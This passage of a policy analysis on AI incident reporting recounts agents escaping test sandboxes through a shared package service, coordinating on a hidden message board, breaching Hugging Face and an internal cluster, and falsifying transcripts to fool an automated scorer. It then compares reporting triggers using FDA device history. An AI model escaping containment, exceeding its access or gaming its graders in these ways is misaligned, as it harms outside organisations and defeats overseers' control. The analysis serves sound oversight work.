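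The harm was slight, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although the company closed the post quickly, other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. If the model had published customers' data, people would likewise have seen it before the company closed the post.

OpenAI called the failures it saw in this model "novel" because its pre-deployment tests had not captured them. Earlier models had not broken out when given the task, but only because they were less persistent and gave up on posting to GitHub. This is the hard case, in which a known risk appears in a more capable model. Under the drug rules the event would probably count as unexpected, because the model did something more serious than earlier models had done. "Novel" is therefore a fair description, although OpenAI already relied on a sandbox and so had evidently foreseen that a model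 might try to reach the outside world.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

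One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so luck rather than a safeguard prevented the damage. The damage would probably have been limited to lost work, so "low severity" may be correct. But OpenAI should base that judgement on what the command would have done, as American device makers must when they consider a recurrence.

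In its post, OpenAI said it had restored limited access and had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The post doesn't give the number of sessions, so this evidence is hard to weigh. It also doesn't date the GitHub event or name any authority that OpenAI told about it. The public learned of the event at least several weeks after it happened, because access had already been restored for that long when the post appeared.

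### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a shared internal service. They used this service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

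OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that traces the same behaviour back to the spring.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training left each other notes in the package service. | |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet. Some used other people's exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face. | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
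| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of the package service. | An alert led responders to the message board. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents made the service unavailable. | Responders opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and told its supplier about a flaw. |
| 7–8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. |
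| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | |
| 19–21 July | Agents took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. | An alert on 19 July started an investigation. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. This harmed another company, though nobody was physically hurt. The events of May and June were closer to near misses, except that agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May. OpenAI found no evidence of a link between that activity and the July breach.

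Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says that they "should have".

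Better detection alone would not have prevented the breach, because the alert of 27 June came two weeks before it. Responders understood that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network, but they let the test continue. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know that the message board existed when they were deciding whether to restart the tests. The responders' findings had not reached them, much as Babcock & Wilcox's warning about its reactors never reached the control rooms.

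Requiring OpenAI to notify an authority in May might have helped even if the authority had done nothing, because someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done and who was responsible for fixing it. Responders could then have found that record in July. An internal rule could have had the same effect, but only if staff had followed it.

### Whether the July breach was a recurrence

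Whether the July breach was a recurrence depends on how OpenAI describes its root cause. In June, agents exploited a flaw in the package service to gain administrator control. Responders blocked that route, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses failed. The agents then found a separate, previously unknown flaw. If the root cause is the particular flaw, the July breach was a new event.

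If the root cause is that agents with blocked tasks look for a way out through a shared service, July repeated May. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to get out through the package service and failed. On 12 May another agent left the first note on the message board because it needed a file that was missing from its task. In ExploitGym, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

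(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

The second description is more useful for preventing another breach, because a developer can fix one flaw and leave the agents' tendency unchanged. OpenAI's rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet less than two days later, just after midnight on 8 July. The three failed attempts on 6 July were weak evidence that the repair had worked, because a persistent agent looks for another route when one is blocked.

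The earlier events may have made the later one more likely. OpenAI trained the main model behind the breach while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. Researchers who reviewed one of that model's training runs found that probing of the surrounding computer systems had increased. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply, which a developer counting only the total would have missed.

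A similar problem arose after the breach, on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. Repairing a safeguard that an agent has broken through therefore includes searching for anything the agent left behind.

### The safeguards OpenAI had relied on

OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a reasonable way to run a test, but it meant OpenAI relied mainly on isolation, through the sandbox and its network controls. Many sandboxes shared the package service, which was a weak point, so an agent that found a way through it could tell the others.

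OpenAI did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software used with customers' models could reduce a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task by a factor of more than 100. Both findings suggest that OpenAI had effective barriers available and did not use them. The monitoring estimate may be too favourable, though, because OpenAI improved the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

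Three outside researchers examined the breach over six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the July message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

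They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, always on a small scale. In the observed cases, the agents tried to fool the automatic scorer, not human reviewers. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Even if that is right, a developer that wants to compare a new event with an old one needs logs that its agents cannot alter.

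Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their report did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's handling of the breach, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The report is strong evidence about what the agents did that week, but the public still depends on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June and of who knew about them.

### Who was told, and when

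When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

The two companies needed each other's evidence to identify the attacker. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. If the victim had been a smaller company with poorer records, identifying the attacker might have taken much longer. An authority that received reports from both sides could routinely match this kind of evidence.

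How quickly OpenAI informed Hugging Face depends on what counts as discovery. It did so on 20 July, which was one day after the alert of 19 July, 15 days after the security incident of 5 July, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, and about eight weeks after the first observation in late May. OpenAI could not have reported the breach before it happened on 11 July, but by then it could have warned that its agents had escaped their sandboxes and had been using Hugging Face accounts.

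OpenAI was quicker to notify JFrog, which supplies the package service. It told JFrog about the first flaw on 6 July, one day after opening the security incident, and that notice could protect JFrog's other customers. However, the notice concerned a software flaw, which companies have had established ways of reporting for years. They have had much less practice reporting that an AI agent tends to look for such flaws.

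### How OpenAI classified the breach

In its first disclosure, OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. OpenAI's technical report calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents mounting an unauthorised attack. But the report also describes the underlying behaviour, cheating on a task to earn a reward, as a long-standing problem in all current frontier language models, and OpenAI had studied it for a decade.

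Both statements can be true, because the cheating was known and its scale and consequences were new. In the drug rules' terms, the breach was far more severe than anything OpenAI had listed. The company had also foreseen part of the mechanism, since it had designed the network controls to prevent unauthorised outside connections.

OpenAI's description of the breach as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" is harder to accept. The report lists three factors: impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. OpenAI trains its models to be persistent and admits that it struggles to ensure every training task can be solved as intended. Agents had been exchanging messages through the package service since May. By July, each factor was either common or already known to someone at the company.

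### Anthropic's breaches and the Medicare files

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations, Anadolu Agency reported. The breaches occurred during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, so the earliest became public at least three months after it happened. In one breach, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

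Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfiguration, treating them more as a configuration error than as a new risk. Misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real organisations, but not why the models attacked them. If a developer records only the setting it got wrong, a later attack made possible by a different wrong setting will look unrelated. The EU device rules avoid this problem because their exemption for known side-effects does not cover malfunctions.

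The behaviour appeared beyond one developer's tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

Another OpenAI incident became known out of chronological order. In June an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and gave notice on 10 September, at least 72 days after the event. The company took between 32 and 91 days to discover the event, then between 10 and 40 days to give notice.

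A deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an event can shorten only the time between discovery and reporting. Late discovery also affects any test for recurrence. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, it did not know that one of its agents had reached the Medicare files about a month earlier. An official judging in July whether the breach was a first occurrence would have had an incomplete list of incidents. A developer that finds an older event should therefore add it to the reports it has already made about similar ones.

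### New controls, and another escape

After the breach, OpenAI changed its rules for responding to alerts. If staff who receive one of the most severe alerts cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the responders had already confirmed that the agents' activity was real, so under this rule they would probably have had to stop the test.

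OpenAI is also developing triggers for escalating misbehaviour internally. They include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. An attempt counts even if it fails or repeats earlier behaviour. This is much closer to a rule for near misses and recurrences than anything in the May framework. However, the triggers determine whom OpenAI must alert inside the company, and it is to notify affected outsiders "where appropriate".

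In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring, alignment and containment as urgent. The company's plans included two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, so that one failure would not be enough for an agent to escape.

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. No harm is known to have followed. This was a recurrence after a fix, if judged by the agent's behaviour rather than by the particular flaw. It came less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan to prevent a recurrence. Some of the planned controls may not yet have been in place, so the escape is better evidence that containment was still inadequate than that the finished design doesn't work.

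In September, OpenAI stopped the affected run, reported the event by the 25th, and said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It reported the event within five days, although the agent had done far less damage than those that attacked Hugging Face. After the first observation in May, OpenAI had taken about eight weeks to tell anyone outside the company that its agents were escaping.

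## Ways of writing the reporting rule, compared

A law that requires developers to report incidents needs to specify what triggers a report. Most proposals use one of six triggers or a combination of them.

| Trigger | The rule in one sentence |
|---|---|
| Actual harm | Notify the authority of every event that leads to serious harm. |
| New risks | Notify the authority of every event whose kind or severity the baseline document does not describe. |
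| Every near miss | Notify the authority of every event that led to serious harm or could have done so. |
| Fixed list | Notify the authority of every event on a published list, whether or not it did harm. |
| Failed mitigation | Notify the authority of any evidence that safeguards no longer keep a known risk at the level the developer accepted. |
| Two speeds | Notify the authority of grave events at once, and send it a summary of all other events every quarter. |

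Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and pesticides, and concluded that it is still unclear how best to define a reportable AI incident. They did not weigh the burdens of reporting against its benefits. Arguments for or against each trigger therefore rely on scattered experience from other fields.

### Waiting for harm

EU law and US state laws mostly use the harm trigger. It is simple to apply, because a death or a power cut is hard to dispute, and it produces few reports. But the authority learns about a failing safeguard only after the failure has caused harm.

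Supporters can reply that a new authority should start with a few grave events and add others once it can handle them. After reviewing 21 studies and comparing 11 reporting systems for health, transport and digital security, Gailmard and colleagues similarly recommend requiring reports only of narrowly defined, high-severity events at first. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which monitors the safety of medical products, began with narrow criteria and expanded as its systems matured. But Gailmard and colleagues count security breaches and emergent malicious behaviour as high-severity events, so their proposal is broader than a harm trigger.

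A narrow reporting rule works only if someone later widens it. Gailmard and colleagues suggest expiry dates, periodic reviews, or letting an agency redefine reportable events. A harm trigger makes such reviews harder because regulators get no evidence from it about the events it excludes. The gap in California's SB 53 became obvious because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed their breach without being legally required to.

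A threshold that applies to each event separately can also miss harm that builds up. Gomez and colleagues discuss how thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on their five-point severity scale, while millions of images would rate 4 or 5.

### Exempting known risks

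If the only purpose of reporting were to discover new risks, a rule could exempt everything in the baseline document. Readers learn much less from the thousandth report of a familiar fault than from the first, though it may take just as long to read.

The FDA tried something close to this with medical devices from 1997. Under its Alternative Summary Reporting programme, manufacturers could apply for permission to send quarterly summaries of certain well-known events instead of reporting each one. Shuren, the head of the agency's device centre, put the number of exemptions at 108 in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. Product labels often already described the exempted events, and he said the programme had let reviewers concentrate on new and less understood risks.

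In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, former FDA official Larry Kessler describes its origins. About 15 staff were reviewing thousands of injury and malfunction reports a month, many of them so alike that reading each one was "mind-numbing". With a spreadsheet, reviewers could quickly look for new problems and for spikes in old ones, which is a sensible way to watch a known risk.

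Surgical staplers joined the programme in January 2001, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events*. They cut and seal tissue, and a patient can bleed to death if one fails to seal a large blood vessel. In 2016 the FDA's public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went to a database the public could not see. Fewer than 1% of that year's reports were therefore public.

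KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* counts nearly 110,000 malfunctions or injuries from 2011 to 2018, including more than 56,000 malfunctions that the FDA had not previously disclosed. This total covers reports filed under "staples" as well as "staplers", which explains why the public share is much larger than in the 2016 figures. The FDA counted more than 41,000 individual reports between January 2011 and March 2018, including 366 deaths and more than 9,000 serious injuries. The summary programme excluded deaths except in limited circumstances, as Brennan notes in *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2019).

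Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler lock during an appendix operation, searched the public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. The FDA and the manufacturers knew the risk well, but a surgeon who checked the public record could reasonably have concluded that staplers almost never failed.

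The FDA formally ended the programme in June 2019, three months after KFF Health News exposed it. Shuren gave transparency as the reason and did not concede that the summaries had missed any danger. The agency revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions and published the old reports. There were 5.7 million of them according to KFF Health News, and more than six million according to MedTech Dive. Staplers were then still in the FDA's lowest risk class, alongside tongue depressors and bandages. The FDA reclassified them in 2021, and RAPS reports that staplers for internal use must now pass an FDA review before sale.

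This history is weaker evidence against exempting known risks than it first appears, because the FDA did receive the summaries. It had the numbers that surgeons lacked and still left staplers in the lowest class for years. Inspectors before the Ladbroke Grove crash had also known about the signals and not pressed the railway hard enough. But a rule that exempted known risks completely would have been worse, since the FDA would not have had even the summaries. The programme also covered serious injuries as well as minor faults, although a risk can be familiar and still too high.

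Ending an exemption also distorts the figures. Medtronic reported 1,000 staple malfunctions or injuries in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption ended. The public figures therefore showed an elevenfold increase, though the problems themselves may not have become more common. An AI authority that changes its reporting trigger should record the date of the change and have developers recount earlier periods under the new rule where their logs allow it.

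### How many near misses an authority can read

A near-miss trigger would have covered OpenAI's escaping agents in May 2026, weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. It also doesn't require anyone to judge whether a risk is new. But it sets no natural limit on the number of reports. The hypothetical agent that makes 200 forbidden attempts a week would alone generate about 10,400 reports a year.

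Established schemes handle more than that. NASA's aviation scheme received over two million reports between 1975 and 2023, according to Wei and Heim, or about 42,000 a year. The FDA's summary programme received 431,000 device reports in 2014 and 481,000 in 2017, on top of the reports manufacturers filed individually.

Kessler's account suggests roughly how many reports staff can read. If "thousands" meant 3,000 reports a month, each of the 15 reviewers read about 200 a month, or 2,400 a year. At that pace, the FDA would have needed 200 people to read the summary reports of 2017 one by one. An AI authority would need four or five people to read the reports about a single behaviour of the invented agent. Software can now group similar reports, which would lighten the burden, but AI authorities are small. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million for the 2024 fiscal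 year, according to Gailmard and colleagues.

If officials would sort the trigger's reports by the number of barriers that failed and read only the worst, the developer may as well send only those, with a total for the rest. A rule limited to attempts that passed two barriers would reduce the agent's 10,400 reports a year to about one, as long as its barriers worked normally.

Aviation has used a similar solution. Gailmard and colleagues list the Near Midair Collision System as mandatory for American pilots and air traffic controllers. It covers one well-defined kind of near miss, which keeps the number of reports manageable.

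### Leaving near misses to voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for keeping most near misses out of mandatory reporting. The forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper accepts that near misses matter for safety but considers voluntary channels generally better suited to finding and analysing them. It argues that broad triggers produce so many reports that the important ones are hard to find, and that companies will interpret vague triggers differently, so their reports can't be compared.

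The forum also warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so exposes them to reporting duties. Its members' sharing agreement, signed in March 2025, allows recipients to use the information only for safety and security. The forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples that outsiders could check.

The forum represents companies that would have to report, but its argument about volume holds regardless. Wei and Heim share the concern about volume but are less hopeful about voluntary schemes. Few American railways joined the scheme modelled on aviation's, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Labour unions help run some aviation programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

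Gailmard and colleagues note that reports in voluntary systems can be missing or incomplete even when the law protects those who report. They would require reports from the main developers and take voluntary ones from users and from companies that build on the models.

A warning shared in the forum may also fail to reach a company at risk. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents breached in July 2026, was not a member, so a warning that OpenAI shared there in June could have helped rival developers without reaching Hugging Face. In May the forum was still only exploring how to share information with governments.

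A fairly simple remedy for the concern that sharing information with competitors could be used against a developer is to make the duty to notify depend on the event. The developer would then owe the same report whether or not it had told its competitors, so sharing would add little exposure, apart from leaving evidence of when the developer knew.

### A fixed list

The International Health Regulations are binding rules that require countries to notify the World Health Organization of dangerous outbreaks. For certain diseases, notification is automatic. Gomez and colleagues give smallpox, SARS and new forms of influenza that spread between people as examples. A country must report these diseases however many cases there are, and whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate.

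A trigger limited to new risks would leave out smallpox, for example, which doctors know thoroughly and eradicated decades ago. Yet a single case would mean that a disease everyone thought was gone had returned, and other countries would have little time to prepare.

An AI list would need items that staff can recognise as reliably as a laboratory recognises smallpox. Engineers could hardly dispute that a command from a sealed test had reached a computer outside it, but they could argue for weeks over whether an agent that opened one forbidden folder had escaped its developer's control. A list that included commands reaching computers outside a sealed test would have covered OpenAI's agents as soon as they reached the internet in May.

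A list of reportable events leaves out any event its writers did not think of, and it may also miss harm that accumulates from many small events. Gomez and colleagues tested eight criteria, including a short fixed list, on ten incidents to see which incidents required international coordination. That is a higher bar than the one for notifying a national authority.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
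| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored spying with the help of Claude Code; mass production of deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns paid for by Russian military intelligence; websites that planted Russian disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
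| No action (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting with AI; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The researchers escalated five incidents, but only the spying campaign at once. The other four depended on a criterion that groups incidents with a common cause, so a fixed list alone might have missed most of the incidents that the researchers considered serious. The ricin case was difficult for a different reason. Help with such weapons was on the list, but nobody had confirmed that the suspects had used AI.

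The results are suggestive at best, because the researchers chose the incidents and applied their own framework to them. It is also hard to see why the cases of the deepfakes and the chatbot users escalated at a step that requires a severity of at least 4, since neither reached 4 in any single category of harm.

### Evidence that a safeguard has failed

The failed-mitigation trigger is the only one that directly targets a known risk that is no longer under control. It would not require a report for forbidden attempts that match the system card, but it would require one when an update switches off the access control, even if the agent attempts nothing that day. Its main weakness is that the developer judges whether its own safeguards have failed.

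Companies have abused this kind of discretion before. Wei and Heim cite a study of American car makers that had to give a regulator documents about safety defects, under rules that were unclear about which documents to include. Car makers denied that defects existed, answered questions in misleading language, and claimed the problems had nothing to do with safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified. The exemption for encrypted data in some American data-breach laws invited similar evasion.

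A rule can leave the developer less to decide by defining failure with conditions the developer filed in advance, such as seven forbidden attempts in a monthly sample or a barrier out of service for more than a day. Gailmard and colleagues similarly argue that a report triggered by an actual event gives a company less discretion than a periodic assessment of its own risks. Under a rule with filed conditions, the developer would have to report the failure, though it could argue in the report that the risk was acceptable.

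An AI authority could accept reports from a developer's employees, its customers and the suppliers of its safeguards, as well as from the developer. The American aviation regulator similarly receives reports of collisions between wildlife and aircraft from several sources. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of such collisions involving commercial aircraft are reported to the regulator. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten other systems contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7%.

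The reporting rule should rely less on reports from the public. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a faulty product told the seller 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. The rule would therefore need to require businesses that sell services based on an AI agent to pass complaints on.

### Reports as admissions of liability

A developer that reports a failed safeguard in effect admits that its product was less safe than the published description, and a customer suing the developer could use that admission. According to Wei and Heim, individuals and companies commonly give fear of liability as a top reason for not reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the law shielded the reports from use in court. Firms that fear litigation may also keep fewer records, which would weaken any reporting rule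 because every report depends on the developer's logs.

One remedy comes from American device reporting, where filing a report does not count as acknowledging that the manufacturer contributed to the event. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* explains this principle in discussing reports about Essure, a contraceptive implant. An AI law could include the same principle. The reporting form could also be limited to facts, such as which command got past which barrier, and leave fault to a court.

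Gailmard and colleagues suggest going further and protecting companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent. For recurrences, this protection would need a limit, or a developer could keep reporting the same failure without repairing it. The protection might lapse if the failure returned because the developer had not made a repair it promised. People harmed by the event should also keep the right to sue over it and to obtain the original logs, so that the law protects only the act of reporting.

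Confidentiality involves a similar compromise, and the stapler case shows how it can harm people who rely on the public record. The FDA had partly corrected this problem in 2017, when it began requiring a public companion report with the number of events in each quarterly summary. An AI authority could likewise publish totals and withhold technical details until the developer has fixed the weakness.

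### Prompt notice with periodic summaries

A two-speed rule would give the authority data on near misses without requiring thousands of separate reports, but the FDA programme shows that serious events can be overlooked in the slower channel. That channel was meant to save time on familiar events, but in the first nine months of 2018 it still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports, according to data cited by RAPS.

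Summaries can also obscure how many events they cover. Under a related exemption, makers of pelvic mesh could file one injury report with a spreadsheet attached. KFF Health News found a spreadsheet with 1,175 patient injuries, which would have appeared as one report in a count of public reports.

The FDA's replacement programme is better designed. Manufacturers of more than 5,600 types of device may send quarterly summaries of malfunctions, which go into the public database. They may not use summaries for deaths or serious injuries, and the FDA can still demand individual reports when public health requires it. An AI rule could copy all three conditions. It could also require individual reports of a known risk again whenever the risk crosses a threshold the developer set in advance.

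Delay is harder to avoid. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 26 May 2026 and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. A summary for April to June would have arrived before the breach only if OpenAI had filed it within ten days of the quarter's end. Evidence that agents are escaping their test environment should therefore go through the fast channel, even if they have done no harm.

For grave events, Wei and Heim suggest that the company file a short first report and amend it as it investigates. This would largely address the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports when the company has to give a root cause it may not have found yet.

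### Five events under the six triggers

The invented developer's card predicts 2 forbidden attempts in each monthly sample of 10,000 tasks, and the developer has set an alarm at 7. Suppose the fixed list includes any command that passes every barrier, and the two-speed rule treats such a command as grave. The triggers can then be compared on five events:

- The monthly sample contains 2 forbidden attempts, and the access control blocks both.
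- The sample contains 7, and the access control blocks them all.
- A command passes all three barriers, but the folder it reaches is empty.
- The developer retrained the agent in March to stop searching other customers' folders. In May the agent tries again, and the access control blocks it.
- The agent writes a false account of its work, which the card does not mention, and the monitor stops it at once.

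| Trigger | 2 blocked attempts | 7 blocked attempts | All barriers passed, no harm | Same failure after a fix | New behaviour, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | No | No | No | No | No |
| New risks | No | No | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Every near miss | Yes, 2 reports | Yes, 7 reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a false account could do serious harm |
| Fixed list | No | No | Yes | No | No |
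| Failed mitigation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two speeds | In the summary | In the summary | At once | In the summary | In the summary |

The harm trigger misses all five events, including the one in which damage was avoided only because a folder was empty. The other triggers give the most consistent results for that event. Whether the new-risks trigger covers it is debatable, because the card describes forbidden attempts but, according to the card, three barriers stop them.

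An increase from two blocked attempts to seven changes neither their kind nor their severity, so the new-risks trigger does not require a report. Drug regulators address this gap by separately requiring reports when the rate of a known reaction rises. The fixed list would not cover the increase either, unless its drafters add an item for it.

The new-risks trigger gives developers a reason not to update their cards after fixing a failure. If a developer deletes the failure's entry after the fix and the failure later returns, it counts as new and must be reported. The developer can avoid having to report the recurrence by leaving the old entry in place.

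The failed-mitigation trigger misses the false account, because the developer had made no claim about that behaviour and the monitor worked. Other developers might still want to know about it. Combining this trigger with the new-risks trigger would cover the last four events and leave out the first, which only confirms the card. With 20 risk categories and an alarm at 7 in each, the developer would send about one false alarm a year, compared with more than 10,000 reports under the near-miss trigger.

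The two-speed rule eventually covers everything, but its summaries can hide the differences between events. The attempt in May would add one to the quarter's total of blocked attempts and look like the attempts predicted in the card. To make it visible, the developer would have to separately list failures that return after a repair and give the repair date.

Some failures produce no event to count. For example, if the access control is off overnight but the agent attempts nothing forbidden, no command passes a barrier and no customer is at immediate risk. Of the six triggers, only failed mitigation clearly requires the developer to report such a failure.
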